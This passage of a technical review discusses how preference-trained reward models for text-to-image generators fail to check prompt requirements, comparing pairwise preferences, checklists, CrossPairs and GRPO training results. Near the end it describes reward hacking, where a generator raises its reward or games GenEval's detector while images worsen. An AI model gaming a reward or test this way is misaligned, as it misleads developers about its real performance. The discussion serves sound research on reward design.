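In this example, raters have to notice the fault more than 46% of the time for the correct image to score higher, or more than 76% of the time if the rival looks better by 2.0. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't change the margin of 0.85. It would only make the estimate of the 70% more precise, to within about five percentage points with a hundred comparisons and almost exact with a million.

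The calculation assumes that the effects of looks and correctness are additive. But raters who notice the swap may reject the faulty image however good it looks, leaving only the other 60% to choose by looks. The faulty image would then win 44% of the time instead of 54%. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this result along with the other two, so the fitted scores would only approximate the three.

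*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how the fitted score compromises when choices depend on something the reward model can't see, such as whether the rater noticed a fault. With unlimited data on all pairs, the score ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an output wins against the alternatives.

Scoring images by their average win rate can put a faulty image first even when most raters notice the fault. Suppose a dataset has three images for a prompt: a plain correct one, a beautiful one with swapped colours, and a fairly attractive one with swapped colours. 60% of raters notice swapped colours and always prefer the correct image, while the rest choose by looks. The correct image then wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. The beautiful image wins 40% of its comparisons with the correct one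 and all of its comparisons with the other faulty one, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward models are trained on only a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalize across prompts, which obscures this rule in practice. The example still shows that the fitted score can depend on which other images are in the dataset.

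### Why raters split

A win rate of 70% also doesn't show why the other 30% chose differently. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices identify only the average preference, if people with no preference toss a coin. They don't reveal how many people had no preference or how many firmly disagreed. Three very different groups of raters could produce the same 70%:

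| What the raters do | Correct image wins | A rater changes their answer when shown the pair again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone notices on 40% of viewings and otherwise tosses a coin | 70% | 42% |
| 40% always notice, and 60% never do and toss a coin | 70% | 30% |
| 70% always want the right colours, and 30% always prefer the swapped ones | 70% | 0% |

Attentive raters would help in the first two cases. In the third, everyone has already seen the swap, and the developer has to tell people to follow the prompt.

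Saravanan and colleagues show that two additions to the data recover the missing information. Letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference, and asking the same person twice reveals how much of the disagreement is stable. Abstention helps less when the images also differ in looks, because a rater who missed the swap may confidently choose the image whose lighting they prefer instead of abstaining.

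Asking raters to choose among more than two options may also help separate their deliberate judgments from their quick impressions. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models choices that come from two mental processes at once. It finds that choices between two options aren't enough to separate the deliberate ranking from the other process, but that adding choices among three options is. The result is about an idealized decision-maker, but a rater who forms a quick impression of an image and only sometimes checks it against the prompt may be a similar case.

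### Finding which difference mattered

Most pairs of generated images differ in several ways. Suppose that in every pair the correct image also looks better by the same amount, and that it wins 86% of the time. The total margin is about 1.85, but the data don't show how to divide it:

| Margin from correct colours | Margin from looks | Predicted wins for a plain correct image against a better-looking faulty one |
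|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | 0 | 86% |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 46% |
| 0 | 1.85 | 14% |

All three rows fit the training data equally well, but they give different results for the most important comparison, which the data don't include. If the two images differ only in the colours, their win rate gives the first margin directly. Pairs with the same image but different prompts similarly isolate the match.

In general, the differences between outputs must vary in enough independent directions. With six requirements and one measure of looks, fitting a simple additive score requires at least seven pairs of outputs, and no pair's differences can be a linear combination of the others'. Real datasets probably satisfy this, but looks and correctness tend to go together because better generators improve both. If differences in looks and correctness had a correlation of 0.95, a developer would need roughly ten times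 as many comparisons to estimate each margin as precisely as if they were uncorrelated.

Defenders of whole-output judgments can reply that a reward model pools evidence across prompts, so images of scarves and kettles with swapped colours also help it learn about red cups. In a large dataset the faulty image is sometimes the prettier one, which helps to separate the effect of the fault from the effect of prettiness. Even a weak preference is then easy to detect. If raters notice a type of fault only 40% of the time, a hundred well-matched pairs are usually enough to show that it lowers an image's chance of winning.

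*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo et al., 2026) recovered explicit criteria from only 256 preference pairs. A vision-language model explains each human choice and proposes general rules, then scores both images on every rule. A logistic regression keeps the rules that best predict the choices and weights them. This is good evidence that whole-output choices contain information about what people value. But the vision-language model must already be able to check each rule, and the preferences determine only which rules are kept and their weights. The final score is a weighted sum, so a strong result on one rule can offset a failure on another.

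Pooling helps with noise and with surface features that happen to accompany correctness. It doesn't increase the 0.85 margin, which reflects what raters chose. A developer who knew which part of the score came from violations could multiply that part by ten. But they would first have to separate the requirements within the score, and formal results suggest that this is often impossible from comparisons alone.

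In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) model raters who judge outputs on several objectives. A rater comparing two outputs can prefer one, call them equal, or call them incomparable because each is better at something. The answer depends on the total difference across objectives and on how unevenly that difference is spread. With enough varied comparisons, a developer can recover the total score for every output. With two objectives, the developer can also recover the individual scores, except for which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of individual scores fit the answers equally well.

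For example, suppose one image beats another by 3 on colour and ties on count and position. Under this model, raters would respond the same way if it were instead worse by 1 on colour and better by 2 on both count and position, because the total would still be 3 and the spread would be the same. Changing every image's scores in this way would leave all the answers unchanged. Ordinary choices between two images contain even less information because they lack the "incomparable" answer. In general, a developer therefore can't split whole-output preferences into objectives and then apply the log-sigmoid transformation.

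*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) fits several reward functions in order of priority. This suits a request in which correctness comes before looks, but the method can find that order only if people's choices mostly follow it. HPSv2's raters, however, had instructions to put a clearly better-looking image first.

Separate labels avoid much of this work, and a six-item checklist can give more than six times as much information as a choice between two images. When the correct image wins 70% of the time, a choice gives only about 0.12 bits about which image is correct. If generators meet each requirement independently 70% of the time, an accurate checklist gives about 5.3 bits about a single image. A checklist takes longer to fill in, but even six such choices would give less than one bit in total. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (2026) finds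 a similar advantage for a learner trying to identify the best of several options. When every observation shows the result on each objective, adding objectives that aren't redundant can reduce the number of observations needed.

### Learning when full successes are rare

A perfect score can still be a poor teacher. GRPO, the algorithm that compares images within a group, gives each image an advantage:

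$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes images with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards in a group are the same, the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantages to zero in that case, so the generator learns nothing from the group's rewards.

With an all-or-nothing reward, this happens whenever no image in the group is fully correct. Suppose a generator meets each requirement 70% of the time, independently of the others:

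| Requirements | Fully correct images | Groups of eight with no correct image | Images needed for a 90% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 3% | 6 |
| 6 | 12% | 37% | 19 |
| 10 | 3% | 80% | 81 |

A generator most needs to improve on longer specifications, but these provide the fewest useful groups. According to *Learning on the Job* (2025), a pass-or-fail reward gives the strongest signal when the success rate is 50%. To reach that rate with six requirements, the generator would already have to meet each one about 89% of the time.

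Developers can generate more images and discard groups in which all the rewards are equal, but generating the discarded images still uses compute. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a study of visual Sudoku puzzles, postpones prompts that are too hard until the model has improved. For language models, *MDP-GRPO* (2026) varies the randomness of sampling so that fewer groups receive identical rewards.

Partial credit is a more direct solution. If the reward is the share of six requirements met, all eight images in a group will get the same reward in only about one group in 5,000. Preference scores are also graded and almost never tie, so they have the advantage of giving the generator a signal even from the 37% of groups that contain no correct image. But if each violation lowers the score by 0.85 and a better appearance raises it by 1.0, the score can rank a better-looking image with two violations above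 one with a single violation, and the signal then points in the wrong direction.

A score built as a conjunction can also give partial credit. Suppose a checker gives 0.95 to every requirement it considers met and 0.05 to every other one. Each failure then lowers the sum of the scores' logarithms by 2.9, and it lowers their ordinary average by a fixed amount too. GRPO rescales rewards, so the two produce identical advantages. They differ only when the checker is less sure about some requirements than about others. The product without the logarithm is much closer to all-or-nothing. With six requirements, it falls from 0.74 with no failures to 0.04 with one and 0.002 with two.

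Partial credit has its own risk. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that training can stall on mediocre outputs when they are much more common than good ones. In the simplest version of their model, the push on an output is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose that 1% of outputs meet both of two requirements, 40% meet one and the rest meet neither:

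| Reward for meeting one requirement | Average reward | Push on fully correct outputs | Push on half-correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.008 | 0.116 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | −0.004 |

Partial credit reinforces half-correct outputs about 15 times as strongly as correct ones, so they dominate before the correct ones can. The all-or-nothing reward reinforces only correct outputs, but a group of eight outputs would contain one just 8% of the time.

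Shang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to satisfy two formatting constraints. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, one constraint was much easier and partial credit still taught both quickly, even when the all-or-nothing reward failed. The theory suggests one reason image models might be less prone to stalling. If partly correct and fully correct outputs are similar, raising the probability of one also raises that of the other, and a picture that meets five of six requirements may have a lot in common with one that meets all six.

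The risk is greater in Sudoku, because one wrong digit makes the whole solution wrong. *AdaC-GRPO* reports that giving a model credit for partly correct grids taught it to satisfy local constraints while violating global ones.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, used both kinds of score for images of coloured shapes. They judged success with a product of pass-or-fail checks but trained the generator with a weighted sum of partial credits. They multiplied this sum by a penalty to discourage the generator from mastering one easy constraint and ignoring the rest. The generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, initially got only 2.8% of images fully correct. If every prompt had been equally hard, about 80% of groups of eight images would have contained no fully correct image.

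Training on easy scenes raised the share of fully correct images to 28.3%, and training on a mixture that included complex scenes raised it to 46.6%. On scenes harder than any in the easy set, training on easy scenes achieved 79% of the mixture's improvement in partial credit for counts, but only 55% of its improvement in getting every count in an image right. For relations, the figures were 64% and 46%. Training on easy scenes made the generator more reliable on single constraints, but it needed training on complex scenes to meet many of them together.

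## What preference-trained reward models detect

If a reward model can predict most human choices from how good the images look, it may learn little about the specification from those choices. Ma and colleagues report that an aesthetic predictor, which scores images without using the prompt, picked the image people preferred in 76.8% of pairs from HPSv2's test set. CLIP, which compares the image with the prompt, picked it in 65.1%. The aesthetic predictor did much worse on the test sets of ImageReward (57.4%), PickScore (56.8%) and HPSv3 (59.9%), so this shortcut is more useful in some datasets than in others. To measure how well a reward model uses the prompt, researchers need a test where an image's attractiveness doesn't help predict the right answer.

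### One image, two captions

Su and colleagues built such a test, in which the reward model scores the same image with two captions, one correct and one wrong. For example, the captions might be "two red cups to the left of a blue bowl" and "two blue cups to the left of a red bowl". The model passes if it scores the correct caption higher, so guessing would give 50%.

The images and captions come from existing tests of visual understanding. Winoground pairs captions that use the same words in a different order. SugarCrepe's wrong captions add, replace or swap objects or attributes. WhatsUp covers positions such as "above", and CVBench covers relations and counts. The first column below shows how often each model predicts people's choices on ImageReward's test set, and the other columns show accuracy on the caption tests.

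| Model | Predicts preferences | Winoground | SugarCrepe, swaps | WhatsUp, positions | CVBench, relations | CVBench, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 61.6% | 54.6% | 64.9% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 83.9% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 72.1% | 85.9% | 79.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6% | 83.4% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% | 70.5% |

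The three older models score at chance on positions and relations, and only slightly above chance on CVBench's counts. But they are correct 82% to 96% of the time when the wrong caption adds something that isn't in the picture.

HPSv3 is far better than its predecessors at positions. But ImageReward, trained on about an eighth as many comparisons and built on an older base model, beats it by almost 12 points on swaps. More preference data and a stronger base model therefore didn't improve every skill, although they should have if the case for whole-output judgments were right.

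The test is a little unfair to preference-trained models, because ordinary training never asks them to compare scores across captions. Comparisons leave the zero point of the scale undetermined for each prompt, so a model can rank images perfectly and still fail. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Image | Caption: red cups, blue bowl | Caption: blue cups, red bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Red cups, blue bowl | 5.0 | 6.5 |
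| Blue cups, red bowl | 4.0 | 7.5 |

For each caption, the correct image scores higher, so best-of-n selection would work. But the first image scores higher with the wrong caption, so the model passes only one of the two caption tests. Subtracting 2 from the right-hand column would fix this without changing how the images rank for either caption. A caption-test score near 50% is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model would choose badly between two images.

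### Real generated images

Preference-trained models look better in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025), which compared 12 automatic scores with human ratings of 2,400 generated images. The prompts, images and ratings came from T2I-CompBench++. The table gives rank correlations for some of the scores, and the last column is my average over all eight categories. HPS is the predecessor of HPSv2.

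| Score | Colour | Positions in the picture | Counts | Complex prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| PickScore | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| HPS | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| TIFA | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
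| DA-Score | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

ImageReward has the second-highest average, just behind VQAScore and ahead of every method based on separate questions. It ranks first on shape and texture, while HPS ranks first on interactions such as holding a guitar. Kasaei and colleagues conclude that no score is best at everything. They also found that question-based scores are often close to the maximum, which makes good images hard to tell apart.

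ImageReward's scores can correlate with human ratings of positions even if it performs at chance on WhatsUp. The rated images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and several methods from the same period, which often left out objects. If a prompt asks for a girl to the left of a horse and the picture has no horse, people give it a low rating, and a model can do the same without distinguishing left from right. As generators stop leaving objects out, the reward model needs the skills that the caption tests measure. VQAScore's clear lead on complex prompts also suggests that ImageReward does poorly when an image must meet several requirements at once.

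Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, make almost the opposite complaint. They argue that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP care too much about matching the prompt, and so mark down images that are richer than the prompt describes. Their explanation treats CLIP's score as a ratio of information:

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

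Here $I(t)$ is the information in the text, $I(v)$ the information in the image, and $I(v;t)$ the information they share. If the prompt contains 4 units of information, a plain image with 5 units, 3 of them shared with the prompt, scores 0.67. A rich image with 16 units, including all 4 from the prompt, scores only 0.50 because the extra detail makes the denominator larger. This is an analogy, since CLIP doesn't measure information directly, but it gives a plausible reason why a detailed background could lower the score.

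To test the idea, Ba and colleagues had a language model expand 360,000 short prompts and generated a richer image from each. Images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo scored lower on average with the expanded prompts, but PickScore's average fell only from 22.03 to 22.01. In their test set, PickScore ranked the richer image above the one a user had chosen in 75.4% of pairs, compared with 71.6% for HPSv2, 58.0% for ImageReward and 52.8% for CLIP. So the older preference-trained models usually favour the richer image, and any penalty for richness appears in only some pairs.

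Ba and colleagues also assume, without checking, that the richer image is the better answer to the prompt. Their new metric, ICT, learns to give each richer image the maximum score for containing the prompt's text. If expanding the prompt "two red cups" added a third cup, ICT would still learn to score the image as a perfect match for the original prompt. Their second model, HP, does not take the prompt as input. Ten annotators preferred images from a generator trained with HP to those from the original generator 70.9% of the time, compared with 56.2% for one trained with ICT. I take this as further evidence that an image can win a comparison on looks alone, even when the instructions ask people to consider the prompt too.

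### What preference training takes away

The most worrying result in the caption tests is the comparison between HPSv3 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was not trained on preferences. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores an image by its probability of answering "Yes" to "Is this a good image of" the caption, and it predicts preferences poorly. HPSv3 predicts them about 10 points better, but it scored 16.6 points lower on Winoground, 11 lower on WhatsUp and between 17 and 24 lower on the three parts of SugarCrepe. The only caption test where it scored higher was CountBench, which tests counting up to ten, and the gain was 1.2 points.

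Su and colleagues seem to be mistaken, though, in naming Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's base model. Ma and colleagues say in their paper that they used the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B, but they list a Qwen2.5 model on HPSv3's download page, which may explain the confusion. Some of the apparent loss may therefore be a difference between two generations of Qwen.

Two better-controlled comparisons still show a loss. When Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-2B on ImageReward's preference data, its accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its average accuracy on the eight caption tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. Its accuracy on one of them, WhatsUp, fell by 18 points. With SmolVLM2, a model of similar size but different design, the caption average fell from 76.1% to 69.4%, while preference accuracy rose by less than 3 points. These results are better evidence of the effect of preference training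 than HPSv3's larger losses, because they compare each model with itself before and after training.

These results don't show that training removed the model's information about what "left" means. Before training, the score is the probability of a word. Afterwards, a new layer computes it from the model's internal state. The network might still contain information about positions that the new layer barely uses. Whether the information is missing or unused matters little to someone selecting images with the score, but it affects which repairs might work.

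### Three repairs that fell short

Su and colleagues first tried changing less of the model. They normally trained the last nine layers of Qwen3-2B's language model, but they also tried training only the last four, and then using LoRA, which restricts each update to a small set of adjustments. These versions kept slightly more visual understanding and predicted preferences slightly less well, but none came close to the original model. Earlier checkpoints did worse on the caption tests, so training for too long doesn't alone explain the loss.

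Next, they averaged the weights of the original and trained models:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{trained}}$$

The merged model is the original network at $\lambda = 0$ and the fully trained one at $\lambda = 1$. Merging sometimes gives a model the strengths of both. Here, intermediate mixtures scored higher on preference prediction than a linear interpolation between the endpoints' scores, but the fully trained model still scored highest. On visual understanding, the mixtures scored below the linear interpolation and did especially badly when $\lambda$ was small.

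The third repair removed the new layer and trained the probability of "Yes" directly on preference pairs. This largely preserved visual understanding, which fits the idea that much of the loss of understanding comes from how the score is read out. But preference accuracy was about 2 points lower than with the usual method.

The formula may explain some of that shortfall. It applies the sigmoid to the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Even when the model gives one image a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0, the formula predicts the choice with only 73% confidence. Training on log-odds would remove this limit. A developer who mainly wants correct images might reasonably accept losing 2 points on preferences to keep most of the visual understanding, though Su and colleagues reject the method because they want both.

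### Removing looks from the comparison

Their own remedy is to train on CrossPairs, which have the same form as the caption test. Sharing an image removes its looks from the comparison, so the model has to learn the match. To separate the two, Su and colleagues take the average reward for image $x$ over all prompts and treat whatever is left over as the match:

$$a(x) = \mathbb{E}_c[r(x,c)], \qquad m(x,c) = r(x,c) - a(x)$$

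In an ordinary pair, the appeal term $a(x)$ can limit what the model learns about prompt match, because the size of each update depends on how wrong the prediction is. If the model rates two images equal on match but rates the chosen one 3 higher in appeal, it already gives the observed choice a probability of 95%. The gradient on the score is then about a tenth of what it would be at 50%. Once the model can recognise the more appealing image, such pairs do little to teach it whether the cups are red.

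A CrossPair compares a correct caption $c_w$ with a wrong caption $c_l$ for the same image $x$, so $a(x)$ cancels and the loss depends only on $m(x,c_w) - m(x,c_l)$. The model can reduce the loss only by changing how its score depends on the caption, and the comparison doesn't require two equally attractive images.

Anything that depends only on the caption cancels in an ordinary pair but remains in a CrossPair. A model could therefore learn that cups are more often on tables than under them, and pick the more plausible caption without using the image. Some of the data prevent this. In ColorSwap, for example, each caption is correct for one image and wrong for another, so always preferring the same caption doesn't help.

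Su and colleagues combined CrossPairs from five datasets with ImageReward's preference pairs:

| Source | Pairs | How the wrong caption differs |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes | 8,750 | attributes swapped between objects |
| SpatialSense, photographs | 9,712 | a relation reversed |
| VSR, photographs | 6,664 | a relation reversed |
| TallyQA, photographs | 10,318 | the count changed by one |
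| ColorSwap, AI-generated images | 2,000 | colours swapped between objects |
| ImageReward's data | 119,765 | ordinary pairs: same caption, two images |

About 24% of the mixture consists of CrossPairs. The next table shows what they did for Qwen3-2B, with the same training method throughout.

| Qwen3-2B | Predicts preferences | All caption tests | Winoground | SugarCrepe, swaps | WhatsUp, positions | CVBench, relations | CVBench, counts |
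|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 55.3% | 85.4% | 75.9% | 93.4% | 91.2% | 87.3% | 60.4% |
| Preference pairs only | 66.3% | 78.4% | 66.8% | 84.4% | 73.2% | 78.9% | 59.0% |
| With CrossPairs | 66.3% | 85.3% | 71.6% | 91.9% | 92.2% | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The average returns almost exactly to its original level, and the model is no worse at predicting preferences. But part of that recovery comes from counting, where the score ended more than 11 points above the original model's. The Winoground score regained only about half of what it had lost, and the score on CVBench's relations got worse, even though two of the sources train relations directly. SmolVLM2 recovered less, with its average rising from 69.4% to 73.6%.

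The caption tests have the same form as the new training data, so a better check uses two images and one prompt. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du et al., 2024) contains such pairs, and in each pair one image verifiably matches the prompt better. A vision-language model chose the pairs from existing datasets, and people checked them. CrossPairs raised Qwen3-2B's accuracy on these pairs from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points on counts, 7.9 on positions, and 6.9 on actions, which no CrossPair was designed to teach. The improvement therefore extends beyond comparing captions, but the model still picks the wrong image almost a third of the time, which is too often for it to check specifications reliably.

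Su and colleagues also turned the same sources into ordinary questions with known answers, such as "how many?", and trained on these alongside the usual preference training. This raised the average on the caption tests to 82.2%, a gain more than half as large as the one from CrossPairs. The questions and answers evidently account for much of the CrossPairs improvement, and the paired format adds to it.

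### Better scores, better images?

For best-of-n selection, Su and colleagues generated 50 images for each *GenEval* prompt and used each score to select one. The figures are the share of selected images that passed.

| Score used to pick | SD-Turbo | FLUX.1-Schnell |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2B with CrossPairs | 64.5% | 78.1% |
| HPSv3 | 62.4% | 75.5% |
| UnifiedReward | 62.0% | 74.5% |
| ImageReward | 61.2% | 74.9% |
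| VQAScore | 61.1% | 75.3% |
| PickScore | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| HPSv2 | 57.9% | 71.8% |
| CLIP | 57.3% | 75.7% |

The new model beat the best alternative by 2.1 points with one generator and 2.4 with the other. The 4.0% in the abstract appears to be the model's average lead over all seven alternatives. On a third generator, SANA, it led by about 4 points with 40 images, while on Bagel it was roughly level with HPSv3.

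These gains are small next to the differences in the caption tests. Leaving out CrossPairs made selection only marginally worse, and not for every combination of generator and number of candidates. I'd expect this if some of the failures on the caption tests came from scores that aren't comparable across captions, since selection never compares scores across captions. CLIP came last with SD-Turbo but second with FLUX.1-Schnell, about 4 points ahead of PickScore and HPSv2, which both build on CLIP. Preference training may have made those two worse at selection when the candidates were already fairly good, but it seems to have helped with SD-Turbo.

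The difference was much larger with reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from Pick-a-Pic and tested it on *GenEval*. With the reward model trained only on preference pairs, accuracy fell from about 46% after 10 rounds of training to about 39% after 50. With CrossPairs, it reached 61.5%. The aesthetic score was 6.42 in both cases. The same flaw probably did much more damage here because training keeps moving the generator towards whatever the reward model scores too highly, whereas selection can only choose among images the generator already makes.

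Su and colleagues obtained the 61.5% score without guidance, a standard step that pushes each image closer to its prompt. *DiffusionNFT* (2025), which introduced the training algorithm, reports that this generator scores 24% on *GenEval* without guidance and 63% with it. The training therefore raised the unguided generator to about the level it normally reaches with guidance. The comparison between the two reward models is still fair, because the generator ran without guidance in both cases.

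Ban and colleagues found a similar conflict with HPSv3 itself. Training the same generator on HPSv3 alone raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered the share of requirements it met by about 14%, as measured with separate questions.

These results are strong evidence against relying on ordinary preference pairs. Adding 37,444 CrossPairs to fewer than 120,000 comparisons improved selection more than HPSv3's much larger dataset and model did, which supports the view that well-chosen pairs matter more than their number. The repaired model still uses a single score, so the results aren't evidence against using one. CrossPairs changed the information in the data, because its labels resemble checklist answers more than a person's taste.

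Ordinary preferences can sometimes teach more than Su and colleagues' results suggest. *DRM* (2026) uses a reward model built from an image generator and trained only on human preferences. Optimising another generator with it raised accuracy on *GenEval* from 50% to 80% for counts and from 52% to 70% for attribute binding. Part of this gain may come from the image generator inside the reward model, since learning to draw a specified number of objects already requires some ability to represent number. But if a different base model can prevent the damage, the preference data isn't the only cause.

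## What image generators learn from each kind of reward

The cleanest test of what a reward teaches is to train one generator several times, changing only the reward. The closest comparison between PickScore and rule-based checks falls slightly short of this because its runs come from two papers. But both runs used the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the same training algorithm, Flow-GRPO, with *GenEval*-style prompts.

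### PickScore against *GenEval*'s rules

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts from random noise and follows a learned direction $v_t$ in small steps until it has an image. The starting noise fixes everything that follows, which is a problem for GRPO, because reinforcement learning works by making some random choices likelier than others. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add fresh noise at every step and adjust the direction to compensate:

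$$dx_t = \Big[v_t + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_t\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dw$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished image, $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the image), $dw$ is the fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The adjustment keeps the distribution of images the same as before. Each step is now a random draw with a known probability, so the algorithm can generate 24 images for a prompt, compare their rewards, and make the steps that led to the higher-reward images more likely.

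Liu and colleagues took their reward from *GenEval*'s own detector, with partial credit. For counts, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}$$

so an image with three or five giraffes earns 0.75 when the prompt asks for four, and one with two giraffes earns 0.5. For colours and positions, an image earns part of the reward once it has the right number of objects, and the rest if the colours or positions are right too. The generator therefore gets a useful signal even from groups without a fully correct image. Liu and colleagues also chose more prompts from the categories where the generator was weak, with seven about position for every five about counting and three about attribute binding.

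In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator with PickScore and changed how the algorithm assigns credit. Ordinary Flow-GRPO credits every step with the score of the final image, so a step that ruins the layout gets the same credit as the later step that fixes it. Their stepwise version estimates the finished image after each step, scores the estimate, and credits the step with the change in score.

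| Reward | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| PickScore | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| PickScore, stepwise credit | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| *GenEval*'s rules | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

PickScore raised counting by 14 points and binding by 7, but with ordinary credit it left position unchanged. The rules raised position by 75 points. PickScore's failure on position was expected, because it couldn't distinguish left from right in the caption tests. Its success on counting is more surprising, because it was hardly better at distinguishing counts in those tests. One possible reason is that images with the wrong number of objects often have visible flaws as well, such as two clocks merged into one, and people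 penalise those flaws whether or not they count the objects.

The size of the gap is less certain than it looks in the table. Savani and colleagues also trained on *GenEval*'s rules and reached 0.87 after 400 GPU-hours with stepwise credit. They report 0.72 for ordinary Flow-GRPO after the same number of GPU-hours, only 0.04 above the PickScore run. So the 0.95 is probably due in large part to longer training, and nobody knows what the PickScore run would have scored with as much computing.

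Training with a better preference model also gave better results. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, stepwise training reached 0.74 overall in 60 GPU-hours, with 0.73 on counting, 0.34 on position and 0.66 on binding. Savani and colleagues explicitly mentioned objects, attributes and relationships in their instructions to UnifiedReward, which may have helped.

The comparison also has a more basic flaw, because the rule-based reward is the same as the test. *GenEval*'s detector scores many images from good generators incorrectly, so a generator trained on its scores can gain points by drawing objects in whatever way the detector recognises most easily, an advantage that training on PickScore does not give.

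### What carries over to other tests

Tests that played no part in the reward are fairer. Liu and colleagues ran their rule-trained generator on *T2I-CompBench++*, whose objects and relations differ substantially from those in the training prompts:

| | Colour | Shape | Texture | Positions in the picture | Positions in depth | Counts | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.799 | 0.567 | 0.734 | 0.285 | 0.374 | 0.593 | 0.315 |
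| After training on *GenEval*'s rules | 0.838 | 0.613 | 0.724 | 0.545 | 0.447 | 0.675 | 0.320 |

The generator improved most by far at positioning objects, so it did learn something about "left of" that the detector alone can't explain. It got slightly worse at texture and hardly changed on interactions such as holding, and the reward has no rule for either.

The skills also extended to new objects and larger numbers. After a generator trained on 60 kinds of object, its score for positioning 20 other kinds rose from 0.26 to 0.84. After training on counts of two to four, it drew five or six objects correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. Both tests still used *GenEval*'s rules to judge correctness, but the generator can't have memorised these prompts.

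Rule-based training helped less with longer specifications. Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, tested the same kind of rule-trained generator on *GenEval 2*, where prompts have up to ten requirements. Its score rose only from 18.1 to 23.4 out of 100. *GenEval*'s prompts have at most four requirements, and the generator was trained to combine only that many.

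One remedy is to train on longer prompts and order them by difficulty. In *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) generate prompts of controlled difficulty from a network of objects, attributes and relations. They reward the generator based on the average probability of a "yes" answer across questions about each part. The generator kept improving for longer when prompts went from easy to hard than when they came in random order.

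### When training goes too far

A generator's reward can keep rising after its images have stopped improving, or while they get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, they found that reward hacking takes a different form under each kind of reward. They measured image quality on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts. Their measures included DeQA, which rates distortions and damaged textures. Higher is better on every measure.

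| Training | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| *GenEval*'s rules, no penalty | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| *GenEval*'s rules, with penalty | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
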